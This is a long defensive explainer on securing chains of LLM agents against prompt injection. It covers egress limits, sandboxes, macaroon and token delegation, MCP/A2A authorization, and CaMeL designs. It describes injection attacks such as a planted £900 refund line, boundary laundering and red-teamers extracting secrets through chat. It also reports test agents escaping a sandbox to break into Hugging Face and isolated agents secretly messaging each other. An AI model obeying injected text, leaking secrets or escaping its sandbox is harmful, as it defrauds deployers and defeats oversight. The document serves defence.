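To prevent DNS rebinding, the tool server has to look up the host name, check the resulting IP address against a list of forbidden ranges and, if it is allowed, connect to that same address without looking up the name again. Syed recommends blocking private network ranges, addresses that refer to the machine itself, and the "link-local" range that contains the cloud metadata service.

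A tool that calls one known service rarely needs to follow redirects, so Syed recommends that servers refuse them by default. If a tool does need them, the server should repeat the full address check at every redirect, because checking only the first address would leave the Toolbox's redirect flaw in place.

**Denying outbound traffic by default.** Both of those checks are code in the tool server, which a programmer can forget or get wrong. The operating system, the container or the network can enforce a separate rule that blocks every outbound connection except those on a short list. The refund agent, for example, needs to reach the payment service, the case agent and the company that hosts its language model. If an injection made it try to contact any other address, the connection would fail.

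The three limits overlap, but they do not protect against the same flaws.

| Limit | Redirect flaw | Token flaw | Path flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the address when connecting | Stops requests to internal addresses | No effect if the attacker's address is public | No effect |
| Refuse redirects | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Deny outbound traffic by default | Stops it unless the new destination is on the list | Stops it unless the attacker's address is on the list | No effect |

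A short list of allowed addresses is hard to write for a tool that must open any link a customer sends. The retailer could instead run the photo tool on a separate network that can reach the public internet but has no route to internal services. The retailer would still have to block the metadata service, which a cloud machine can reach without going through the company's network.

NVIDIA's testers report that strict outbound limits slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They could not open a direct connection to the agent's machine, so they had to do everything by persuading the agent. That meant keeping the conversation on course, getting past output filters and starting again whenever the agent began refusing. NVIDIA published no measurement of the difference, and an attacker with more time than a test team might put up with the delay.

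Each agent can run in its own sandbox, an environment such as a container or virtual machine that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can use. If the support agent and the refund agent shared a sandbox, an attacker who got the support agent to run code could look for the refund agent's credentials on the same disk. The firewall would also have trouble applying different rules to the two agents, because their traffic would come from the same place. If each has its own, the support agent's sandbox can be set up without a route to the payment service.

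The sandbox has to contain everything that handles untrusted input. ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, treats every server as untrusted, so it runs each one in its own container. But Miggo's *Security Advisory* reports that when ToolHive's own code was working out how to log in to a remote server, it fetched addresses supplied by that server without blocking private addresses or restricting redirects. A malicious server could therefore try to reach the internal network through ToolHive instead of through its own container.

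Services that several sandboxes share can also connect them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated test agents exchanged messages through a shared board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR). A file store or software cache that every sandbox can use therefore belongs in the retailer's reachability graph.

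Programmers often pass secrets to a program through environment variables, which are settings the program can read from memory. This avoids writing the secrets to disk and is reasonable when the company wrote all the code that runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print the secrets. NVIDIA's testers also found tokens in code repositories, command histories and files where command-line programs store login details.

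NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a secrets manager and loading each one only into the process that needs it. When a task requires a credential, the agent's owner should issue a short-lived one with narrow permissions, then revoke it when the task ends. For the refund agent, a small program outside its sandbox could hold the payment key and add it to approved requests. The agent could then ask for a refund without being able to reveal the key.

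The Toolbox's token flaw shows how this arrangement can fail. A program outside the model's control held the token but attached it to requests for any address. Any program that holds a secret therefore also needs a fixed list of destinations that may receive it.

### Misuse of a permitted connection

Network limits control which machines an agent can contact, regardless of its reason for contacting them. If the refund agent sends £900 to the wrong card, it uses the same connection to the payment service that it needs for every correct refund. The program and the address are the usual ones, and encryption normally hides the amount and the card from the firewall.

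The path flaw is the same problem in conventional software. The Toolbox contacted the host its operator had chosen, so even a perfect list of permitted hosts would have let the request through. To stop it, the operator would have to restrict the path as well, or give the tool a key that the service accepts only for user records.

Data can also leave by a permitted route. In some of NVIDIA's tests, outbound limits stopped the testers from sending secrets over the network, and the testers had no direct access to the files. They still obtained several secrets by leading the agent step by step until it wrote them in the chat, which the limits could not block because people used the agent through it. The retailer's support agent has a similar exit because it must be able to reply to customers.

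A permitted host may also serve many people. If the retailer allows an agent to use a public code-hosting site, an attacker can open an account there and have the agent send data to it. The firewall checks only the site's name, so it wouldn't block the transfer. The retailer would need to limit the agent to particular accounts and operations on the site, usually through the credential it gives the agent or a proxy that inspects each request.

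## Passing limited authority from agent to agent

A firewall can't distinguish a correct refund from a fraudulent one, but the payment service can refuse any request that exceeds the agent's permission. This helps only if the permission is narrow. The retailer's refund agent has a standing credential, which the payment service accepts at any time for any order. The retailer could instead give the agent authority for one task at a time and ensure that no agent can expand that authority when passing it on.

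The options are easier to compare if the user has rights of her own. Suppose Maria, an employee who may refund any order up to €500, reads a complaint about order 1234. She decides to refund the customer at most €50 and asks the case agent to arrange it. The case agent gives the job to the refund agent, which has to show the payment service that it is allowed to make the payment.

### What the refund agent can present

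| What the agent presents | Whom the payment service can identify | What an injection could make the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| The key of a shared service account | Only the account | Anything the account permits |
| Maria's own token, forwarded | Maria, but not the agent | Anything her token permits, in her name |
| A token exchanged for one that names both | Maria and the refund agent | Anything the new token permits |
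| A token that each holder can only narrow | Whoever the issuer named in it | Anything that every restriction still allows |

A shared account is the simplest option and gives the payment service the least information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a service which receives a fixed key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. If several agents share the key, the log doesn't show which of them paid.

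The other three options use tokens, which are strings that a service accepts as proof of permission. Many systems follow OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues the tokens. A token's scope lists what its holder may do, and its audience is the service that should accept it.

Forwarding Maria's token at least lets the payment service apply her €500 limit. But every agent that handles the token can do anything it permits, including refunds on other orders, and those actions will be logged as Maria's.

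Token exchange, which the standard RFC 8693 defines, replaces her token with a more specific one.

1. The case agent sends the authorization server Maria's token and proof of its own identity.
2. The server decides whether this agent may act for Maria.
3. The server issues a new token that names Maria as the user and the case agent as the one acting for her. It can give this token a smaller scope, a shorter life and the payment service as its only audience.

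When the case agent hands over the job, the refund agent can make its own token exchange. The new token then names the refund agent as the current actor and keeps the case agent in a nested record. Under RFC 8693, a service bases its decision on the user and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. The record helps an investigator, but a payment service that follows the standard would not refuse a payment because an internet-facing agent appears further back in the chain. The standard also allows, but does not require, the server to narrow the permissions of each new token.

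### Permissions that can only shrink

Attenuation means narrowing a permission each time one agent passes it to another. If U is the set of actions the user may take and Gᵢ is the set granted at hop i, the effective permission after n hops is

E = U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An action is allowed only if it belongs to every set, so another hop can remove actions but never add any. Suppose Maria makes her request at 14:00 and wants the permission to be "refund at most €50 on order 1234, within ten minutes". The case agent sets the time limit correctly but writes €80 instead of €50 and forgets the order number.

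| Source of the limit | Orders | Maximum refund | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's rights | Any | €500 | 18:00 |
| Maria's grant to the case agent | 1234 | €50 | 18:00 |
| The case agent's grant to the refund agent | Any | €80 | 14:10 |
| Effective permission | 1234 | €50 | 14:10 |

The case agent's mistakes have no effect because Maria's grant was stricter. An injected request for a €900 refund on another customer's order would fail for the same reason, regardless of any mention of a supervisor in the ticket.

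In the retailer's automated service, however, the customer starts the task rather than an employee. He has no rights at the payment service, so U is empty, and so is any intersection with U. The retailer therefore has to create the first permission some other way. After the customer logs in, ordinary code could look up the order and issue a token with the price and card limits described earlier, which are then passed along with the task.

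### How a macaroon enforces the limits

The payment service needs to check that nobody has removed a restriction. A macaroon, a kind of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, makes this possible with a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key.

The payment service holds a secret key K. It creates an identifier for Maria's permission and hashes it with K to produce the first signature, S₀. Each restriction is then hashed with the previous signature as the key:

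- S₀ = H(K, "number 881: Maria, refunds up to €500")
- S₁ = H(S₀, "order = 1234")
- S₂ = H(S₁, "amount ≤ €50")
- S₃ = H(S₂, "time < 14:10")

The program behind Maria's screen adds the first two restrictions and sends the case agent the identifier, the restrictions and S₂. The case agent adds the time limit, computes S₃ and sends the refund agent the longer list with S₃ in place of S₂. The payment service, which knows K, repeats the whole calculation. If its result matches S₃, it checks the requested payment against every restriction.

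If a prompt injection led the refund agent to delete "amount ≤ €50", the agent would need a signature for the shorter list. It couldn't compute one, because that requires S₁ and it has only S₃. It could add "amount ≤ €900", but the payment service would still apply the €50 limit.

The case agent can still drop the time limit, because it added it itself and has kept S₂. A macaroon therefore prevents only agents further down the chain from removing a restriction, so limits that matter should be added before the first agent receives the token.

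Enforcing Maria's €50 limit also requires a record of past payments. The hash shows that each request must be for €50 or less, but the refund agent could send five such requests before 14:10, so the payment service has to add up what it has already paid on the order. It must also refuse any request with a restriction it doesn't recognise.

Using a macaroon instead of token exchange saves a call to the authorization server at each hop. But only a service that knows the root key K can check a macaroon, which makes macaroons awkward to use between companies.

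### What signed identities add

Anyone who copies the refund agent's macaroon can use it until 14:10. The issuer can reduce this risk by binding the macaroon to a cryptographic key that only the refund agent's program holds. The payment service then requires proof, with each request, that the sender holds the key. This stops a thief who has only the macaroon, but it doesn't protect against an injection, because the attacker is then influencing the program that holds the key.

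The retailer also has to know which keys belong to which agents. In A2A, an agent can sign its card so a caller can detect changes to the address or the listed skills. Ghumare stresses that the caller still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the signature. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, uses an "agent badge", a signed credential that identifies an agent's publisher. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) likewise treats trusting the badge's issuer as a separate decision.

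### What MCP and A2A require

The July 2026 revision of MCP has strict rules about tokens but makes authorization optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that implementations that support authorization over HTTP should follow the specification. Servers that run as local programs should instead take their credentials from the environment, where NVIDIA's testers often found secrets.

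When a server uses these rules, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. A server that calls another service needs a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass on the token it received, so an MCP server must not forward Maria's token to the payment service. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that a client's own credentials stay bound to the authorization server that issued them.

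These rules restrict where a token can be used, but they don't reduce its authority. MCP even has a procedure for expanding it, called "step-up". If a token lacks a permission that the current request needs, the server can name the missing scope, and the client then asks for a new token that covers this scope and everything it requested before. The new token thus combines the permissions in a union, rather than taking their intersection as attenuation does. The user may have to consent, but an injection could trigger the request by making an agent call a more powerful tool.

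The same revision removed sessions from MCP's core. A server that needs to remember something between calls can now give the client a handle, a string the client sends back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or plant a handle can exploit it. The title overstates the problem, since a handle works as a credential only if the server doesn't check who sent it, but each developer is now responsible for adding that check. Mindgard, a security company, reports that a proposal for long-running tasks included a sentence requiring servers to check the client's permission on every task request, but that the published specification omitted it.

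AGNTCY reports that A2A requires an agent to authorise every operation on a task, so knowing a task's number is not enough to read or cancel it. Each agent's developers set the authorisation rules.

Version 1.0 of A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. For example, the refund agent could pause if order 1234 needs a €70 refund but the agent's token allows only €50.

1. The refund agent changes its task's state to "authorization required" and explains why.
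2. The case agent, which is waiting for this task, can put its own task in the same state.
3. The request reaches Maria, who approves or refuses it.
4. If she approves, the new credential should go directly to the refund agent. Any agent that relayed it could read it.

The protocol does not define what Maria's approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it. The current draft says only that the pause itself authorises nothing, and that nobody may assume a credential obtained this way covers later messages on the same task. The retailer has to settle the rest. AGNTCY published an example token that would do so by naming a user, two agents, a task number and one permitted action, but its software does not issue such tokens yet.

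### What the frameworks leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compare existing frameworks and standards with what a chain of agents needs. They assume that an attacker fully controls every model's output, and ask whether an agent could then exceed its delegated authority. They derive eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

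| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Each hop can only narrow it | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Tokens work only for their holder | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Keys change automatically | No | Disputed | No | No |
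| Cancellation takes effect promptly | No | Disputed | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every action | No | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Code outside the model decides | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The three frameworks, which developers use to build multi-agent systems, met none of the requirements by default and were vulnerable to all four threats. MCP was partly protected against stolen tokens, because a token for one server doesn't work at another, but it was vulnerable to the other three threats. "Disputed" marks requirements on which the paper's two tables disagree about MCP. The paper did not examine A2A.

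Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running a real workflow with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and relied on the specifications for MCP and the other standards. Some of their ratings are debatable. For example, they give a plain macaroon a "yes" for tracing authority to a person, which seems generous because a macaroon lists its restrictions but not who added them.

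The paper acknowledges that the frameworks' developers never claimed to provide authorization, so the result shows what a company has to add, not that the frameworks are broken. Adding authorization correctly seems hard. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which over 40% exposed tools without authentication. All 119 servers with OAuth that the survey team tested had at least one authentication flaw.

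Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token at each hop, binds it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could carry out an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token.

That contrast follows from the design, since each sub-agent's token covered only its own small task. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any broker using a sound keyed hash would. The tests used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells a product based on the same principles, have not released the code. The timing result is more useful, because it shows that speed is no reason to leave the check out. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a call to a language model. An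 attacker who could present both a stolen token and the victim's identity did get through, which confirms that binding a token to an identity is only as strong as the identity check.

### Where to check the request

A narrow token has no effect until a program compares it with what the agent is trying to do. Surapani and colleagues describe six places to put that program.

| Place | What it can see | How it can fail |
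|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and inputs | An agent calls the tool by another route |
| In the program that coordinates the agents | The task and the steps so far | It covers only agents in the same framework |
| Around a single tool | That tool's inputs | The tool has side effects it can't see |
| At the tool server or a gateway | The operation, the object and the token | It may not know what the task was |
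| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, programs and connections | It can't judge whether a payment is proper |
| In the service that acts | The final operation | It often sees only who holds the credential |

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, because a check close to the model has more information about the task, while one close to the resource is harder to avoid. They argue this from a literature review, without an experiment comparing the placements.

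For refunds, the retailer's only essential check is at the payment service, because every payment passes through it. The token carries the order number and the limit from the start of the task, which gives the service some of the context it otherwise lacks. A second check in the program that coordinates the agents could detect that a ticket about a kettle has led to a request for the whole customer database.

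This kind of check works poorly on messages between agents. An MCP request names the tool it calls, but AGNTCY points out that an A2A request does not name the skill or operation the caller wants. The receiving agent infers this from free text, so ordinary code has no operation to compare with a rule. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration would have to narrow the caller's permissions and never expand them, or an agent could gain authority by claiming it.

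Existing cloud services provide part of what the retailer needs. Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all restrict which tools or services an agent uses. But the agent's credential does not record which user's task justifies a particular call.

### Stopping a task that has already started

Suppose Maria learns at 14:03 that the customer sent a photo of someone else's kettle. She cancels the task and the case agent stops. The refund agent may keep running, because it already has its instructions and a token that is valid for another seven minutes, and it could still spend money in that time. A sub-agent that keeps running after its supervisor has stopped is called an orphan.

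A2A lets a task continue after the program that requested it has gone, so that long tasks can survive a crash or a software update. This also makes orphans possible. Ghumare advises developers to test this behavior by killing the client in the middle of a task. The protocol has a cancel command, but it cancels only one task at a time. Whoever stops the case agent also has to find the tasks it started, which version 1.0 added a way to list. They then have to find any further tasks started by the agents working on those.

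The retailer can also stop them through revocation, which means cancelling a permission before it expires. With macaroons, the payment service can refuse identifier 881. Every version the agents made from Maria's permission carries this identifier, so all of them stop working at once. To stop only one branch of the work, the retailer would need a restriction that names that branch.

Exchanged tokens are harder to revoke because each is separate from the token it came from. If the payment service checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept the refund agent's token even after the authorization server has revoked Maria's. To prevent this, the server has to record which token came from which, and the payment service has to query the server or receive updates from it. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker kept such a record and refused a token whose parent it had revoked.

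Revocation depends on somebody noticing a reason for it. Surapani and colleagues list many reasons, including a finished task, a change to the agent's model or prompt, a leaked credential and a detected injection. Short-lived tokens expire even when nobody notices. The retailer could issue a token for two minutes and have ordinary code renew it for as long as Maria's task stays open. An orphaned refund agent would then lose its authority within two minutes, but legitimate refunds would also fail whenever the renewal code had a fault. Neither revocation nor expiry recovers a payment that has already gone through.

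The retailer can do all this because it runs every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this arrangement singular governance and notes that an organisation no longer controls the whole system once other organisations' agents take part. If the case agent had delegated work to a courier's agent, the retailer could refuse that agent's tokens at its own services, but it could not make the courier stop that agent or any others that agent had started.

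### What a narrow token still permits

An injection can make an agent use any authority its token contains. If a customer lies about a cracked lid, the refund agent can pay him €50 even when the token is valid, the identity is verified and the record of the delegation is complete. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused deputy, meaning that it blocks actions outside the delegated task. Signatures don't expose the lie either, since they identify only the sender. Integrity labels address a separate problem by recording whether an untrusted source influenced the data.

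The intersection formula also doesn't record who chose each limit. Suppose Maria had set no maximum and left the case agent's model to choose one after reading the ticket. The stranger's text could then have influenced the limit, and the model might have written €500. When judging the worst case, the retailer should therefore leave out every Gᵢ that a model chose after reading outside text. Only the user's rights and the limits that people or ordinary code set give firm protection.

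Small permissions can also add up. A thousand complaints may produce a thousand valid tokens, each authorizing a €50 refund, so the retailer still needs a limit on total refunds. For data, Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent may combine several permitted reads into something the user had no right to learn. They list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

Tokens also do not protect against flaws in the software around them. AGNTCY cites OpenAI's test agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, as an example of authority that was too broad. But AGNTCY also says those agents escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. Narrower tokens might have reduced what the agents could reach afterwards, but would not have prevented the escape.

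The greatest practical difficulty is that whoever sets the limits has to know the task first. Limits are easy to set for "refund at most €50 on order 1234". But if Maria writes "sort out this complaint", the right answer may be a refund, a replacement or a call to the courier, and she can't tell in advance which permissions the agents will need. A token that covers every possibility lets an injected instruction do more harm, but with a narrow one the agents will interrupt her with requests for permission, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

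Researchers have tried to derive the limits automatically from the user's words. Surapani and colleagues describe one such system, PAuth, but note that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. The retailer can avoid most of these problems for refunds because they follow a few fixed patterns that a programmer can write down once. Open-ended research and software repair have no such patterns, so the owner of an agent that does them will probably have to choose between granting broad permissions and answering frequent questions.

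## Separating agents that read outside text from agents that act

Narrow permissions limit the damage an injected instruction can do, but the instruction still reaches the agents that hold those permissions. A company can also arrange its chain so that outside text never reaches those agents in a form they could follow as instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

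- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a spam email and follows its instruction to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients.

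### A chain can break the rule while every agent obeys it

Each of the retailer's four agents seems to pass the test.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive data or systems | Changes things or writes to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Case agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Records agent | No | Yes | No |
| Refund agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| The whole chain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

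The table wrongly counts a message from another agent as trusted, and the same mistake lets the £900 line through. If every agent that outside text can reach gets a "yes" in the first column, the case agent and the refund agent both have all three properties.

The words "within a session" make this mistake easier. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, and an agent that receives a task usually starts with a fresh window, but the task can carry the stranger's text into it. Meta also advises developers to look for the path from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect. Applying the rule to a whole chain fits that reasoning, although all of Meta's examples involve a single agent.

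The retailer needs the chain to have all three properties, because strangers write the complaints and the retailer has to pay refunds. But it can restrict what passes between the agent that reads complaints and the agents that act on them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

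| Pattern | How it works | What outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside text | The inputs to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
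| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the model that plans handles the result only by a label | The content behind the label |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then runs on the outside data | The data inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The action the model chose from the message |

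Every pattern makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because they doubt an agent built on current models can both handle arbitrary tasks and give reliable guarantees.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

The strictest arrangement for the retailer is to give outside text to a model that has no tools and can return only a few fixed fields. The support agent would lose its reply tool, and ordinary code would send customers standard replies. In place of a summary, the case agent would receive this:

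| Field | Allowed values | What ordinary code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Four digits | The order belongs to the customer who is logged in |
| Reason | Damaged, faulty, wrong item, part missing, late, never arrived, unwanted, other | The reason is one of these eight |
| Amount | Whole pounds | The amount is no more than the customer paid |

The support agent can no longer pass on the extra line in the kettle complaint, even if its model treats the whole injection as true. There is no field for a supervisor's approval or a new card, and the code rejects £900 because the kettle cost £38.

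The restriction also makes the case agent much easier to test. For order 4471 there are 8 possible reasons and 38 possible amounts, so an attacker can choose among only 304 messages. The retailer could run the case agent on each message several times and check what it does, which would not be feasible with free text.

An attacker can still give a false reason. He can say the lid was cracked when it wasn't, ask for £38 when a new lid costs £5, or pick "never arrived" because the retailer asks for no photo in that case. If the code didn't check who owns an order, he could claim a refund on somebody else's. But a customer could tell the same lies on a web form with drop-down menus, so the injection gains him nothing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that searches files for invoices. If the model that reads each file can answer only yes or no, an attacker can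 at most get a malicious file accepted as an invoice, which he could also do by writing a real one.

The protection disappears if someone adds a "notes" field, if the case agent can open the original complaint in the ticket, or if the records agent reads customers' delivery notes and repeats them in its report. Each of those routes needs the same restriction. Complaints that don't fit the first seven reasons have to go to an employee, since a free-text description of "other" would let the stranger's words back in. The design therefore requires staff time, and the amount depends on how many complaints are unusual.

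A programming language can enforce a similar restriction. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model answers by writing a program, and a checker rejects the program before it runs unless its result has the type the developer asked for. If the developer asked for a whole number, the checker also rejects any program that accesses files or the network. An agent can give its sub-agents a stricter type than its own but never a looser one. The type limits the form of the answer and what the program may do, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

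### A plan made before reading

Some tasks need more than a few fields. An assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe, has to handle whatever the calendar contains. With the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes down two steps, reading today's calendar and emailing John Doe, before the program fetches the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can alter the text of the email.

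The pattern relies on the requester being trustworthy. That works for Maria, the employee who asked for a refund of at most €50 on order 1234, but not for the retailer's automated service, where the request comes from the customer. If the case agent's model wrote its plan from the customer's message, the injection in that message could change the plan. The retailer could instead have a programmer write one plan for all refund requests and use the customer's message only to fill in the values.

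### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design that combines a fixed plan with a record of where each value came from. It uses ordinary code to connect two models. The privileged model plans and never sees outside text, while the quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools.

Suppose Maria asks for a refund on order 1234 of whatever amount the customer requests in his complaint.

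1. The privileged model reads Maria's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the complaint, extracts the amount and pays it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the complaint without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the complaint and returns an amount.
4. The interpreter records that this amount came from the customer's complaint.
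5. Before paying, the interpreter checks a policy. The retailer's might say that an amount taken from a complaint can't exceed the order's price, and that the card must come from the order database.

If the complaint contains a request for €900 on another card, the quarantined model may return 900, but the policy then blocks the payment. The other card never enters the program, because the program was complete before any model read the complaint.

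The policy matters as much as the plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes an attack on CaMeL in a smart home. The owner asks the agent to give her daughter access to the front door and says the daughter's ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker has added text giving his own ID, so the agent grants access to him. A policy against taking IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request. A workable policy would have to check that the ID belongs to the daughter, using a list that guests can't edit.

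### How many tasks CaMeL loses

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those runs had no security policies, so they show only how many tasks fail because of planning in advance. A policy can make more tasks fail by blocking something the user wanted, as it would have in the smart home.

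Developers of competing defences, who had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL, have reported that it completes few tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 31.0% completion with 99.3% of attacks blocked. On three newer sets of tasks, covering GitHub, daily life and shopping, CaMeL completed nothing, because its planner couldn't express them as a full plan. However, the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents.

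Unfinished tasks also make the security figures look better. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacks that failed against CaMeL in runs where the user's task also failed. In 4,706 of these runs, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, often returning the text it had retrieved. An agent that stops so early has little chance to do anything harmful. The runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, with no special adjustment, and a stronger planner might have got further.

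Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues found came from committing to a plan too soon. Sometimes the agent learned that it needed another step only after a tool returned its result, when it could no longer add one. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

Longer tasks make advance planning harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. All of these figures come from benchmarks, which may be harder or easier than a company's own work. Refunds should be among the easier tasks to plan, since they follow a few patterns that rarely change.

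### Protected agents in an unprotected chain

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a chain is safe if every agent uses CaMeL. They built a system with an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends notifications. All three ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2, without policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

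1. The database agent fetched the records. Its privileged model never saw them.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the records. Its privileged model never saw them either.
3. The orchestrator's program put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user and showed it to its privileged model.
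5. That model planned two actions, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Each agent kept outside data away from its own planner, but the next agent treated that data as a trusted request. They also prove that if a tool in such a system can return untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

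Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planner. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the record of each value's origin when the value moves to another agent.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and arrangement.

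| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL cost another 3.2 points of task completion on the maintenance tasks, on top of the 21.6.

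The 0.2% may understate the risk of boundary laundering, because the benchmark's attacks were not adaptive. Nobody had written them to survive a handover between CaMeL agents, yet every attack that still succeeded did so by this route. An attacker who knew about the gap would aim for it. The researchers advise the same caution about GPT-5.5's zero without any protection.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee rests more on its structure than on these tests, so it is better evidence than a low attack success rate alone. But outside data can still determine which planned branch the program takes. The current interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies, where an untrusted value affects another value only by determining whether a line of the program runs. Finally, the proof covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent and they communicate only through calls and answers. The retailer's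 agents also share tickets and a database, which the proof does not cover.

### How integrity labels spread

Integrity labels, which record whether an untrusted source influenced a piece of data, combine by one rule: output is no more trusted than its least trusted input. If L(x) is the trust level of x, then for an output made from n inputs

L(output) = min(L(x₁), L(x₂), …, L(xₙ))

For a language model, the inputs are everything in its context, because any part of the context can affect any part of the answer. One untrusted sentence therefore makes the whole answer untrusted. With two levels, trusted and untrusted, the label spreads through the retailer's chain like this:

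1. The customer's complaint is untrusted, so the support agent's summary is too.
2. The case agent reads the summary, so the ticket and the request to the records agent become untrusted.
3. The records agent reads that request. Its report is now untrusted, even though the price and delivery date come from the company's own database.
4. The refund task is untrusted because the case agent wrote it.

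If the payment service accepts only trusted requests, it refuses every refund a customer asks for, including the legitimate £38 refund. The labels correctly mark each request as influenced by a customer, but they no longer help distinguish one refund from another.

Labelling each value separately slows the spread of untrusted labels. In CaMeL, the price from the database and the reason from the complaint stay separate unless the program combines them, so the payment service can require a trusted price and accept an untrusted reason. This works only if no model reads both and rewrites them as one text.

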